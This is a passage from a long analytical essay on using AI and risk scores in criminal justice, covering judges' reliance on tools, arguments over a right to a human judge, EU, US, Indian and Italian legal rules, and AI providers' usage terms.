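None of these measures shows whether the outcomes were just. A wrongful conviction and a correct acquittal each count as one resolved case. People may leave a bad decision unchallenged because they cannot afford to appeal, and a well-written opinion can reach the wrong result. Reversals on appeal would be more informative but will take years to appear in the records. The researchers found little evidence of more biased language about women or religion, but a judge can discriminate without using biased language. They also built the tool they evaluated, so independent replication is important.

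In the chat logs, judges used nearly 60% of their prompts to ask for information and about a fifth to have JudgeGPT carry out something they had already decided. The remaining fifth raise a further concern because judges asked it to do more of the judging itself, such as assessing the right decision, supplying the reasoning or writing an order with little input from them. The logs do not show how often judges then adopted its answer.

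### Too much following or too little?

Most of the evidence suggests that judges don't simply accept risk scores that courts use as advice, though critics often fear they will. Judges overrode more than half of Virginia's diversion recommendations and nearly three-quarters of Utah's recommendations for release without cash bail. There are exceptions, such as the Louisiana parole board members who always followed an unfavorable TIGER rating.

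But judges' tendency to override advice is a problem only if the advice is better than what they would decide without it. In Dane County, following the PSA more often would have meant more needless cash bail. Utah's judges probably followed it too little if cash bail does serious harm. In Virginia, judges' leniency toward young offenders is easy to defend, unlike their unequal leniency by race. The strongest evidence that judges follow advice too little comes from Angelova and her colleagues' study, in which most bail judges would have done better by accepting the recommendations they overrode.

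There is too little evidence to say how judges treat advice from language models. The Pakistani trial measured how much judges used JudgeGPT, but not whether they accepted wrong answers. Results from risk scores may be a poor guide, because a judge can easily dismiss a number from 1 to 6 but may find it harder to reject a draft that looks like a finished judgment and saves her an hour of work. Studies outside the courts also show that people often accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Before adopting a language model, a court could give judges drafts with known errors and count how many they correct.

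## Arguments for keeping the decision with a human

Biased data, poor calibration and unstable answers are reasons to withhold an AI system, but developers might eventually fix them. Even if an AI system could decide guilt and choose sentences as accurately and fairly as a good judge, some judges and legal scholars would still leave both decisions to humans, for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. Others think those reasons are weak, or that acting on them would do defendants too much harm.

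### The case for an AI judge

The law professor Eugene Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, argues that courts should evaluate an AI judge by its opinions and ignore how it produces them. In his test, the AI system and, say, ten average judges do the same ten tasks, and a panel of experts rates the results without knowing who wrote which. The system passes if it does at least as well as the average judge, because it would replace average judges.

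The experts rate how persuasive the opinions are because, Volokh reasons, experts who are persuaded by the argument for a result have concluded that the result is correct. A court could start by having the system draft opinions, then let it decide cases if judges keep adopting its drafts. Volokh treats finding the facts as a separate problem. His main practical worry is that people could hack an AI judge or exploit its glitches.

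Persuasiveness is a weaker test for choosing a sentence than for answering a legal question. A system that can write a convincing opinion for a 6-month sentence may be able to write one just as convincing for 18 months. Volokh answers that the system would write the best argument for each possible result and choose the most persuasive. But that choice would depend on what readers find persuasive, including any prejudices they share. The experts judging the opinions would also need the case file, because an opinion can persuade by leaving out an inconvenient fact. Human judges' opinions have the same weakness, so this is more a reason to improve the test than to prefer humans.

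In *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, Kieffaber (2026) imagines a new country where human legislators write the laws and a state language model called Judge.AI applies them. People could also ask the model for an advisory opinion before they act. Kieffaber argues that textualists, who want judges to apply the words of a statute, have to welcome such a system. Its predictability would help someone checking whether a business deal is legal, but it would help less at sentencing, where statutes often leave the choice open on purpose. Federal law, for example, lists four aims of punishment without stating how much each counts.

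The other argument for AI judges is that not using them also does harm. Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN's independent expert on judges and lawyers, opposes AI judges, but her *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems* (Satterthwaite, 2025) reports that about a third of the world's prisoners are awaiting trial and that Brazil has over 80 million cases awaiting judgment. If an AI system really were as good as a good judge, insisting on humans would keep some innocent people in jail for longer and leave some defendants with a biased judge or the harshest judge in the courthouse.

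Courts can avoid some of this delay without handing verdicts to AI. Brazil's Supreme Court uses a system named VICTOR to help decide which appeals it can hear, a task that takes a person 44 minutes on average and VICTOR a few seconds. In Nigeria, the organization Citizens' Gavel is trying to use AI to help prosecutors assess whether detainees could be released before trial, and hopes to cut the wait from months to days. But if a country has too few judges, faster paperwork will not be enough, and defenders of human judgment have to explain why people should keep waiting.

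### Treatment as an individual

A court should punish someone for what he did, not for what similar people did. A sentence that depends on a statistical prediction punishes him partly for the conduct of others, because the prediction relies on how similar people behaved. JURIST's *Can Algorithms Respect Human Dignity?* makes this argument in terms of dignity, warning that the defendant becomes a data point instead of a person before the law.

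The best reply is that human judges also rely on the kind of evidence this objection targets, which is generalization about groups. A judge who thinks that young men with long records usually reoffend is generalizing too, whereas an AI system could read everything in a particular man's file. The legal scholar Aziz Huq gives this reply in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He adds that governments rely on population statistics for seatbelt and vaccine rules, so it is not obvious why those statistics should be barred from bail predictions.

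Huq accepts that a finding about the past is different. Suppose 90 of the 100 men in a prison yard attack a guard, and no one can tell which 10 stood aside. Each man is 90% likely to be guilty, but a court that convicted on this basis would convict the bystanders too. The evidence against each man is the same whether or not he joined the attack, so the threat of conviction gives him no reason to stay out of it. A witness who says she saw a man hit the guard could be mistaken, but she would probably have said something different if he had stood aside.

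This argument is a good reason to bar any court, human or artificial, from convicting people on statistics alone, and to strictly limit how far a risk score can lengthen a sentence. But it gives no reason to exclude an AI system that bases its decisions on evidence about the individual defendant.

### A hearing and the real reasons

Defendants want a chance to tell their side to someone who can be moved by it. They also want to know the reasons that actually produced the decision, because otherwise they may appeal against reasons that made no difference. An AI system provides neither if it cannot be moved by what defendants say and if its explanations do not match the causes of its decisions.

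The second failure can occur even when a human signs the decision. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes a Nevada plan to have an AI tool analyze appeals over unemployment benefits and recommend a result. A human referee who agreed would sign and issue the decision. The state hoped to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes. In five minutes, a referee can check a draft for obvious mistakes but can hardly work through a contested case, so the claimant might receive reasons that look careful but that nobody had thought through.

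However, judges' published reasons are unreliable too, as the war-crimes experiment showed. Huq adds that officials make many decisions without giving any reasons, as the US Supreme Court does when it declines to hear a case. This matters less for sentencing, because federal judges must explain their sentences in open court. If researchers can one day verify that an AI system's explanation matches what caused its decision, a defendant might get truer reasons from AI than from a judge.

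The right to a hearing is harder to satisfy. Huq doubts that it requires a human, because a rushed hearing before a powerful stranger can be humiliating and some people might prefer an impersonal system. He also worries that human review would add errors. The people who ask for it may be those with the most money or confidence, and a reviewer could reverse correct decisions.

Huq tests his view on the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was denied federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. No one found the mistake until one conscientious person looked into it. Huq would rather audit and repair the system for everyone than give each applicant a human decision. Audits would probably help more people, but Taylor needed housing before the next audit. She needed a quick way to correct a false record, which either a person or a system that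 accepts new evidence could provide.

Being heard by a human matters to some people even if the result would be the same. Satterthwaite quotes a 2025 ruling by Pakistan's Supreme Court, which held that people see justice as legitimate when they believe "a fellow human has truly listened, understood and acted with conscience". The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* quotes a US federal appeals court's warning that the public must not perceive judges as outsourcing their judgment to AI tools.

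Lat notes in *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)* that at least some research finds that people consider human judges fairer than AI judges. But The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* suggests that the public's preference for human decisions may fade, which would weaken the argument from public trust. It would not weaken the argument that a defendant is owed a human listener whatever the public believes.

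### Someone who answers for the sentence

When a judge sends a defendant to prison, the defendant knows who made the decision. The judge can be criticized, reversed and, in serious cases of misconduct, removed. An AI system has no career or conscience at stake, and punishing it would be pointless. If a decision to take away someone's liberty requires a person who is accountable for it, an AI system cannot make that decision alone.

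But other people could answer for the system's decisions. Legislators already answer for sentences when they set a mandatory minimum, which can determine a defendant's punishment before a judge hears the case. A law could make a named official responsible for an AI judge and require the state to compensate people it wrongly imprisoned. Judges are also less accountable than the argument suggests, because federal judges serve for life and defendants generally cannot sue judges for damages over their rulings.

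This reply works for compensating people and correcting a faulty system, but less well for a prisoner who wants to know who looked at his case and decided that he deserved ten years. The official responsible for the system could only tell him that it is usually right. A human signature would not help if the signer had merely approved a draft, and it might make things worse by giving everyone else someone to blame.

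### Someone who could stand in the defendant's place

Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, two American law professors, argue that a person who judges others should be vulnerable to the same kind of judgment. They call this role-reversibility. A judge who sentences a burglar could herself be arrested, tried and imprisoned, but an AI system could not. *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023) concludes that some decisions should stay with humans even if machines come to get better results by every measure.

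One could object that judges seldom become defendants. A prosperous 60-year-old judge is unlikely to stand trial for burglary, and she may poorly understand the life of a 23-year-old defendant. But Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's principle requires only that she be subject to the same law and punishments as the defendant, however unlikely she is to face them.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) raises a stronger objection in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*. He argues that role-reversibility serves other ends, which a society with AI judges might achieve in another way. For example, one purpose might be to stop powerful people from imposing punishments they would never face. If the same AI judge tried legislators and their children, the legislators would have a reason to make it fair. The system itself would not need to be vulnerable, because the people who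 control it would be.

That seems a good answer if role-reversibility is a safeguard against abuse. It fails if it matters in itself that judge and defendant relate as equals who live under the same law. Better technology could not supply that relationship, at least until AI systems could themselves be punished. But keeping human judges would lead to more errors if the AI system is more accurate. If human judges convicted 3 of every 100 innocent defendants and the system convicted 1, keeping humans would mean two more wrongful convictions per 100 innocent defendants, and an innocent defendant could reasonably prefer the system. Role-reversibility is a more convincing reason to choose humans when the two are about equally good.

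### Mercy and departure from rules

Mercy means giving someone less punishment than he deserves. No rule can fully specify when to grant it, because if a rule required the reduction, the law would already owe it to him. AI systems apply rules or patterns from earlier cases, so on this view they cannot be merciful. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez think role-reversibility makes mercy possible, and they conclude that no one could automate mercy, even in principle.

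Brennan-Marquez's more recent position appears softer. UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary of a lecture he gave that February, says only that mercy will be "far harder to automate" than justice. Difficulty would justify a bar only until somebody succeeds in automating the task, whereas impossibility could justify a permanent one.

Some philosophers of punishment oppose mercy. *Mercy in Context* cites Jeffrie Murphy, who called it a vice, and Dan Markel, who argued that it is unfair to both victims and offenders. Mercy can also be unequal, as the racial pattern in Virginia judges' leniency showed. Huq objects that, by definition, nobody has a right to mercy, so the hope of it is a poor basis for a right to a human decision. A defender of mercy could answer that a prisoner with no right to a pardon may still have a right to ask someone who can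 grant one.

Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, argue more generally that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, and that arguments based on the flaws of human judges overlook them. Katz and Zamir found that models balanced law and fairness poorly, which supports this concern, though newer models may do better. In any case, mercy requires only that some human can reduce a sentence, as a governor with clemency power can do without having chosen the original sentence.

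### Independence from vendors and governments

A court has to be independent of the government, which is a party to every criminal prosecution and to many other cases. Whoever trains, instructs and updates an AI judge could influence every decision it makes. A government that wants to control a thousand human judges has to pressure many of them separately, and some will refuse.

Satterthwaite reports that Chinese courts use AI tools to monitor and evaluate judges' decisions, which encourages judges to conform to the tools' results. She also warns that courts may come to depend on a few companies that keep their methods secret. Even simple software can create suspicion. In Poland, a program that assigns cases to judges at random gave 56 cases to one judge in a single draw and few or none to others. The authorities had not published its source code, so outsiders could not easily check for manipulation,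 and a Warsaw court referred the matter to the EU's highest court.

Governments also threaten and reward human judges, and an AI judge cannot be bribed with a promotion. If the courts controlled a system, published it and let anyone test it, interference might be easier to detect than a private phone call to a judge. The argument therefore depends on who controls the system. Control by the courts is hard to guarantee, however, because a government that does not respect them may inherit an AI judge built under one that did.

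Huq agrees that human discretion can be a useful check on lawmakers, and that this could justify keeping humans in some positions. He denies that it creates an individual right, because the purpose of the check is to divide power, which a country could do in other ways.

### A right to a human or a right to a good decision

Huq instead proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", meaning one that meets standards of accuracy, equality, privacy and fair procedure. To support this, he argues that adding human discretion to a formula can do more harm than good, citing the growth in differences between judges' sentences after the *Booker* ruling.

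Huq's proposal, sometimes mistaken for an argument for AI judges, is limited to high-volume decisions where past data allow useful predictions. He would not use machines for morally charged judgments, but he does include predictions made at sentencing. His argument could therefore support letting an AI system estimate the chance that a burglar will reoffend, but not letting it decide how much punishment the burglar deserves.

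Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, also concludes that the right has failed to secure accurate decisions or protect dignity. He proposes protecting human agency by other legal means because keeping a human in the loop is no longer enough. The Nevada plan shows why, since a claimant there would formally receive a human decision. Both scholars give good reasons to doubt that a human signature protects anyone, but those reasons don't apply to a judge who has heard the case and reached her own decision.

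### The UN expert's position

Human rights law entitles people to a tribunal that is independent and impartial. Satterthwaite's report argues that a court meets this standard only if people can have a human judge, and cites the UN Human Rights Committee's view that the right to such a tribunal is absolute. Together, these claims would bar AI judges however good they become. The report is influential but does not bind states.

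The judges she consulted agreed that AI must never replace a human in making final decisions, but they gave different reasons. Some thought that family cases and similar cases need nuance and human understanding. Others thought that only a human verdict could respect a criminal defendant's dignity, and others that AI cannot give a reasoned decision because it cannot reason. She also bases this conclusion on concerns about errors, bias, secrecy, political capture and lost public trust.

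Most of these arguments could justify withholding AI only while they remain true. Errors and secrecy are defects that developers might fix. The claim that AI cannot reason is disputed, and it would be a weak basis for a permanent rule. Only the appeal to dignity clearly supports a permanent bar, but the report doesn't explain why dignity requires a human verdict. Role-reversibility could provide that explanation for readers who accept it.

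Her wording, a right of *access* to a human judge, might also permit an AI system to decide first, if anyone could then have a judge decide the case afresh. The report mentions that some states use or are considering automated decisions under a judge's supervision for high-volume cases such as air passengers' complaints. But it warns that people with small claims may depend heavily on the money and should not have to give up human adjudication. Letting people choose may not solve this, because a man in jail who could have an AI trial tomorrow or a human one in two years would hardly be choosing freely.

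### A fine, a long sentence and a power only to shorten

The table separates what better technology or better institutions could answer from what would remain.

| Argument | What could answer it | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment as an individual | A system that decides on evidence about the defendant | Little |
| Real reasons | Proof that explanations match causes | Little |
| Being heard | A system that responds to what the defendant tells it | The claim that a person must listen |
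| Responsibility | Officials who answer for the system by law | Nobody personally chose the sentence |
| Role-reversibility | Nothing technical, unless AI could be punished | The whole argument, if the relationship matters in itself |
| Mercy | A human with power to reduce sentences | The claim that the sentencer must be capable of mercy |
| Independence | A public system under the courts' control | The risk that a later government takes it over |

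Suppose a camera records a car at 20 miles per hour over the limit, and the law sets a fixed fine. The evidence concerns this driver, the reason is obvious and the state can refund a mistake. The arguments that better technology could not resolve have little weight here, because few people feel that a fellow citizen must face them in person before fining them. An AI system could reasonably decide such cases if a driver who was rushing someone to hospital could easily reach a human. The case is different if the fine would cause a delivery driver to lose her license and her job.

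Every argument in the table applies fully to a ten-year sentence, and nobody can give back the years if the decision was wrong. Also, no test could establish the original assumption that the system is as good as a good judge. Researchers can check whether a camera measured a car's speed correctly, but no later event shows whether a man deserved ten years or seven. Courts would have to compare the system with judges who disagree among themselves, or with Volokh's panel of readers. The case for withholding AI from the final decision is therefore strong here, even for someone who doubts that mercy or role-reversibility matters much.

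In the third case, a judge chooses the sentence and an AI system may shorten it but never lengthen it. A human has heard the defendant and is accountable for the maximum time he can serve, and neither a vendor nor a government can use the system to keep him in prison for longer. He is also unlikely to object to a shorter sentence on the grounds that a machine cannot feel mercy.

Shortening some defendants' sentences might give other people reason to complain. Suppose a court sentences 100 white and 100 Black defendants to ten years each, and the system takes two years off for 40 of the white defendants and 20 of the Black ones. The average sentence is then 9.2 years for white defendants and 9.6 for Black defendants, a gap of almost five months, although nobody's sentence got longer. Victims could object to sentences that are too short, and a corrupt government could use the system to free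 its friends.

Judges might also respond by giving twelve years when they want the defendant to serve ten. Any defendant whose sentence the system then left unchanged would be worse off than before. Such rules can have unexpected effects. Virginia's score for sex offenders could only authorize longer sentences, yet average sentences fell. Limiting an AI to shortening sentences removes most of the defendant's objections to an AI decision-maker, but a court would still need to check who benefits and whether judges have started to add time in advance.

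## What the law forbids, restricts and requires

Several of these arguments have become law, in very different forms. The strictest rules ban a kind of AI system from criminal justice. Weaker ones let courts use AI but require a human to make the decision, or attach conditions such as warnings and explanations. AI companies also set limits in their terms of use. The UN expert's report is not binding, so a defendant's protection depends mostly on where the trial takes place.

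### Bans on predicting crime

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime "based solely on" profiling or an assessment of personality traits. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, such as by predicting their behavior. Recital 42, in the Act's preamble, gives nationality, place of residence, number of children, debts and type of car as examples of characteristics used in such predictions. It bases the ban on the presumption of innocence, under which authorities should judge people on what they actually did.

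A police force would break this rule if it used software to pick out likely burglars by their addresses and debts, with no evidence linking them to a burglary. But the ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment already based on verifiable facts directly linked to a crime, so most of criminal justice falls outside it. The European Commission's *Law Enforcement*, a list of examples, lists tools that predict reoffending in police custody, probation and prisons as allowed, because an arrest or conviction supplies the verifiable facts. It also classifies such tools in criminal courts as "high-risk", a category that the Act permits under conditions.

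The exception fits poorly with the reason for the ban. A conviction proves that a man committed a burglary, but it doesn't prove that he will commit another. If a judge lengthens his sentence because of a risk score, the man too is in prison partly for predicted behavior.

Because of the word "solely", a police force might also try to evade the ban by adding one token fact to a profile. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the Commission's guidelines are meant to prevent this by requiring any additional elements to be real, substantial and meaningful. Nobody knows yet how strictly regulators will apply that test. A year after the Act's bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum found that no authority had announced any enforcement of them.

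India may go much further. In June 2026, a committee of its Supreme Court published draft regulations for AI in all courts and tribunals. According to *Fifty-Seven Million Cases* (rawveg, 2026), they would prohibit risk scoring of any kind, including predictions of reoffending and assessments of eligibility for bail, and no authority could relax the prohibition. If the final rules count simple statistical scores as AI, Indian courts could not use the PSA or COMPAS even as advice. The Hindi newspaper Jagran still described the regulations as a draft in late November 2026.

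### Decisions reserved for humans

Italy's 2025 law on AI reserves for the judge every decision about interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and adopting measures such as a sentence. Courts may still use AI to organize their work and carry out administrative tasks.

China's Supreme People's Court adopted a similar principle in a 2022 opinion. Under the opinion, AI may not decide cases in place of a judge, however far the technology advances. Its results are only for reference, and the judge remains responsible for the judgment. Users may also stop using an AI tool at any time. These rules protect the judge's formal authority better than her independence. As Satterthwaite reported, Chinese courts also use AI to monitor judges' decisions, so a judge who is free to ignore a recommendation may still worry that someone will notice if she does.

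The Indian draft contains two rules, one stricter than the other. According to The Pioneer's *SC releases draft regulations on use of AI in courts* (2026), Regulation 20 forbids using AI to reach judgments, choose sentences or decide whether a witness is credible. Another provision forbids reaching an outcome through algorithmic decision-making "alone". A judge who adopted a sentence proposed by a language model would violate the first rule but could argue that she had complied with the second. The final text should make clear which rule governs.

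### SCHUFA and the human who adds nothing

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person explicitly consents to, or that a law authorizes with suitable safeguards.

For years, it was unclear whether a company could avoid Article 22 by having a human take the last step. The EU's Court of Justice addressed this in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, it gave her only general information, treating the details as a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision about her.

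The Court disagreed and held that producing the score is an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it to decide on the loan. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal. The Court reasoned that if only the bank's step counted, people would have a gap in their protection, because SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the score and the bank could not explain a calculation it had never seen.

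This test depends on how much the score influences the decision, not on who signs it. It would have covered Louisiana parole board members who refused parole to everyone with a moderate or high TIGER rating, even when the rating was officially only advice. It probably would not cover the PSA in Utah, where judges rejected nearly three-quarters of its recommendations for release without cash bail. The Court did not say how often a person must depart from a score before the score no longer counts as the decision.

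The judgment also has limited reach in criminal cases because it interpreted the GDPR, and a separate EU directive governs personal data that police, prosecutors and criminal courts use to deal with crime. The directive also prohibits solely automated decisions that seriously affect someone, but lets national law authorize them if the person can at least obtain human intervention. The similar wording is a good reason to apply the SCHUFA test to the directive as well.

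### What Europe will require from 2027

The AI Act permits most of the tools discussed so far but classifies many as high-risk. *Annex III*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the high-risk categories, including systems that assess eligibility for public benefits, filter job applications, or help judges research facts or apply the law. The table shows how the European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* classifies examples from the courts.

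| What the system does | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Drafts a judgment or its reasoning | High-risk |
| Analyzes the facts, selects precedents and suggests how they apply | High-risk |
| Compares a judge's finished draft with the file and lists facts it does not address | Exempt, if it does not suggest how to resolve them |
| Improves the style of a judgment without changing the content | Exempt |
| Transcribes hearings | Not high-risk |
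| Assigns cases to judges by specialty or workload | Not high-risk |

Under the third row, a system that checks a judge's work can face lighter rules than one that drafts it. The last row is harder to defend because Poland's case assignment program led to a dispute over judicial independence, and the choice of judge can greatly affect a sentence.

The category may also miss some common tools. The Act covers systems that infer from their inputs how to produce an output, and its preamble excludes those that only follow rules written by humans. A nine-item checklist that can be scored on paper might fall outside the Act, even if its weights came from a statistical model.

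None of the high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. It explains that systems already on the market by the new date have to comply only if they are substantially modified later. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest. A court that buys a sentencing tool in mid-2027 could therefore use it for about three years before the duties apply.

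Enforcement may also vary between countries. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, says that national authorities, not the EU's AI Office, will supervise AI in the administration of justice and criminal investigation.

Existing law gives some protection. The Dutch probation service used OxRec, the tool whose calibration Beaudry and colleagues examined in England, about 44,000 times a year. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that an investigation found the tool had misjudged the risk of reoffending in a quarter of cases, relied on outdated data and breached privacy law. The justice ministry told the service to adjust the tool or stop using it. A good validation study in England evidently did not guarantee that the tool would be used well in the Netherlands.

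### Oversight and explanation under the AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* lists what the system must enable those people to do:

- understand its capacities and limits, and detect malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on its output too readily;
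- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure.

These requirements mainly concern the system's design. A judge could have all five abilities and still approve every recommendation without reading the file. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* criticizes how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for automation bias between the companies that provide a system and the organizations that use it. Providers can warn judges about automation bias, but judges also need enough time to resist it, which only the court can give them.

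The Act forbids anyone to act on a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as facial recognition, until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive the second check in policing and border control if it would be disproportionate. The Act does not require a second person to check a risk score or a drafted sentence.

The European Commission's *Article 86* is more useful to a defendant who already has a decision against him, because it gives him a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies if the decision is based on the output of a high-risk system, has legal or similarly significant effects, and in his view harms his health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision does not have to be solely automated, so the right still applies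 when a judge signs it.

The burglar could learn that a score of 5 contributed to his prison term, but not necessarily the formula behind it. EU or national law can create exceptions to the right to an explanation. AlgoSoc notes that Article 86 applies only where the GDPR does not already provide that right.

### State v. Loomis

American courts have mostly dealt with these questions under the constitutional right to due process. The leading case began in Wisconsin in 2013, when prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing from an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales for new offenses. The judge mentioned this when ruling out probation, and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

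Loomis appealed on three grounds. He argued that he could not check the score's accuracy because the company kept its formula secret. He also argued that the score denied him an individualized sentence because it was based on data about groups, and that it took account of his sex.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis in July 2016. It reasoned that he could verify the answers and public records that went into his score, even if he could not see how COMPAS weighted them. The court said an individualized sentence was still possible because the judge had other information and could disagree with the score. It also found that including sex made the predictions more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on his sex as a factor in the sentence.

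The court did restrict how judges may use COMPAS. A score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether he can live safely under supervision. The judge must state other factors that independently support the sentence. Any presentence report with a COMPAS score must also warn her that:

- the company keeps the weights and calculations secret;
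- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular individuals;
- some studies suggest that the scores disproportionately classify minority offenders as high-risk;
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin;
- its makers did not develop it for sentencing.

An unsigned 2017 comment in the *Harvard Law Review* argued that these warnings would probably change little. They tell a judge that criticisms exist but not how serious they are. For example, a judge learns that "some studies" have raised questions about race, but not how large the disparity is or what she should do about it. A judge who reads the same five sentences in every file could reasonably stop noticing them. Chief Justice Roggensack stressed in a separate opinion that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. It would be hard to tell from a transcript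 which a judge had done.

The requirement that judges give reasons independent of the risk score looks stronger, but almost every case contains such reasons, so it is easy to meet. The judge who sentenced Loomis later said he would have given the same sentence without COMPAS. He may well have been right, but no one could check, and the experiments on judges' written reasons suggest that people can be unaware of what influenced them.

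Wisconsin's limits do not bind other states. An Illinois statute forbids using a risk assessment tool as the sole basis for denying pretrial release. Virginia's 2025 statute covers bail, sentencing and parole. It leaves each decision to the judge or other official in charge, requires human involvement, and preserves the defendant's right to challenge an AI recommendation. Since 2019, Idaho has required builders of pretrial tools to open their data and records to the public and has barred them from claiming trade secrets. Louisiana, by contrast, lets TIGER rule out parole automatically.

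### State v. Horcasitas

On 30 September 2026, an Arizona appeals court vacated a sentence because of an AI-generated video, although the AI had made no prediction or recommendation. Gabriel Horcasitas had shot and killed Christopher Pelkey in a road rage confrontation in 2021, and a jury convicted him of manslaughter. At the sentencing hearing, Pelkey's sister played the video, in which a likeness of her brother forgave Horcasitas. Gault (2026) reports in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge* that she wrote the script herself and intended it to sway the judge.

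The video included a statement that AI had recreated the victim's likeness. Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026) quotes the judge as saying, "I loved that AI." He also called the forgiveness genuine, then sentenced Horcasitas to ten and a half years, the longest term available, although the prosecution had asked for nine and the defense for seven.

Horcasitas had not objected at the hearing, so on appeal he had to show a fundamental error, and the court found one. It compared the video with photographs of a murdered police officer's children at his grave, which Arizona's highest court had accepted in an earlier case. Those photographs showed a real event, whereas the video presented the sister's beliefs about her brother as his own words. *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer's sentencing unfair* (Brown, 2026) explains that telling the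 judge the video was artificial did not fix this problem. The court upheld the conviction and allowed the genuine footage of Pelkey that the video also contained.

It is unclear whether the video made the sentence harsher or more lenient, since a plea for forgiveness would normally help a defendant. The judge may have thought that the victim's forgiving nature made the killing worse. The appeals court conceded that the record did not show exactly how the video affected the sentence, but had no doubt that it did.

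This approach is more demanding than the one in *Loomis*, where the Wisconsin court relied on warnings and on the judge's assurance that the score had made no difference. The Arizona court did not treat a disclaimer as enough, and looked at what the judge had said about the material's effect on him. The cases are not directly comparable, because a fabricated statement is easier to call unreliable than a statistical estimate. Horcasitas also benefited because the judge praised the video aloud. If the judge had been just as moved but kept quiet, an appeals court would have had much less to review.

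The practical effect may be small, since Pelkey's sister told Gault she is prepared to read the same words herself at the new hearing, before the same judge.

### Limits set by AI companies

A judge who uses a general chatbot is also bound by its provider's terms. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has the strictest wording on sentencing. Its usage policy of September 2025 prohibits using its products to make criminal justice decisions, including those about parole or sentencing. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 prohibits automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as law and law enforcement "without human review". Like the AI Act, it also restricts crime prediction, barring predictions that someone will commit a crime based solely on personal traits or profiling. Google's policy of December 2024 prohibits automating decisions that seriously harm individual rights, in areas including law, without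 human supervision.

Unlike legislation, these terms apply across borders, and a company can change them quickly. But it can loosen them just as quickly, and a defendant is not a party to the contract. If a judge broke the terms, the provider could close her account, but the sentence would stand unless some rule of law made it invalid. The provider might not notice, because a judge's question about a sentence can look like a law student's. The terms also give little control over open-weight models, which a court can download and run on its own computers.

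### What a signature changes

Suppose an AI system recommends 18 months for the burglar. The judge spends two minutes on the recommendation and signs without opening the file. The table shows how each rule would treat her if it applied in her court.

| Rule | Legal test | Does her signature satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia's statute | A human made the decision | Probably |
| Illinois's bail rule, if it applied to sentences | The tool was not the sole basis | Yes, if she can point to another reason |
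| *Loomis* | Other factors independently support the sentence | Probably, if she cites his offense and record |
| Article 14 of the AI Act | People can understand, override and stop the system | Yes, if the system was well designed |
| OpenAI's and Google's terms | A human reviewed or supervised the decision | Arguably |
| Italy's law | The judge assessed the facts and the law | No, but this is hard to prove |
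| The SCHUFA test | The decision does not draw strongly on the automated result | No |

Most of these rules cover decisions a machine makes alone, which are rare in criminal courts. The more common danger is a person who formally decides but adds nothing to the machine's output, and that person's signature can be enough to avoid the rules. Lawmakers understandably write the rules this way because anyone can check whether a judge signed an order, but nobody can observe how hard she thought about it.

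The SCHUFA test comes closest to closing the gap, but it needs evidence that courts seldom collect. A lawyer might show that a judge's sentences matched the system's recommendations in 95 of 100 cases, but the court would still need to know how she sentences when she hasn't seen a recommendation.

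## Dividing cases between human and machine, and using each to check the other

A machine can decide some cases and hand over the rest to a human, or both can examine the same case and compare their answers. Splitting the cases works well for predictions that later events prove right or wrong, but badly for setting prison terms. At sentencing, how well the human and the machine can check each other therefore matters more.

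### The rule for handing over a case

The basic rule comes from research on character recognition that C. Chow published in 1957 and 1970. Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, state a version that takes account of who receives the case. The machine should hand over a case if

machine's expected error cost ≥ human's expected error cost + cost of review.

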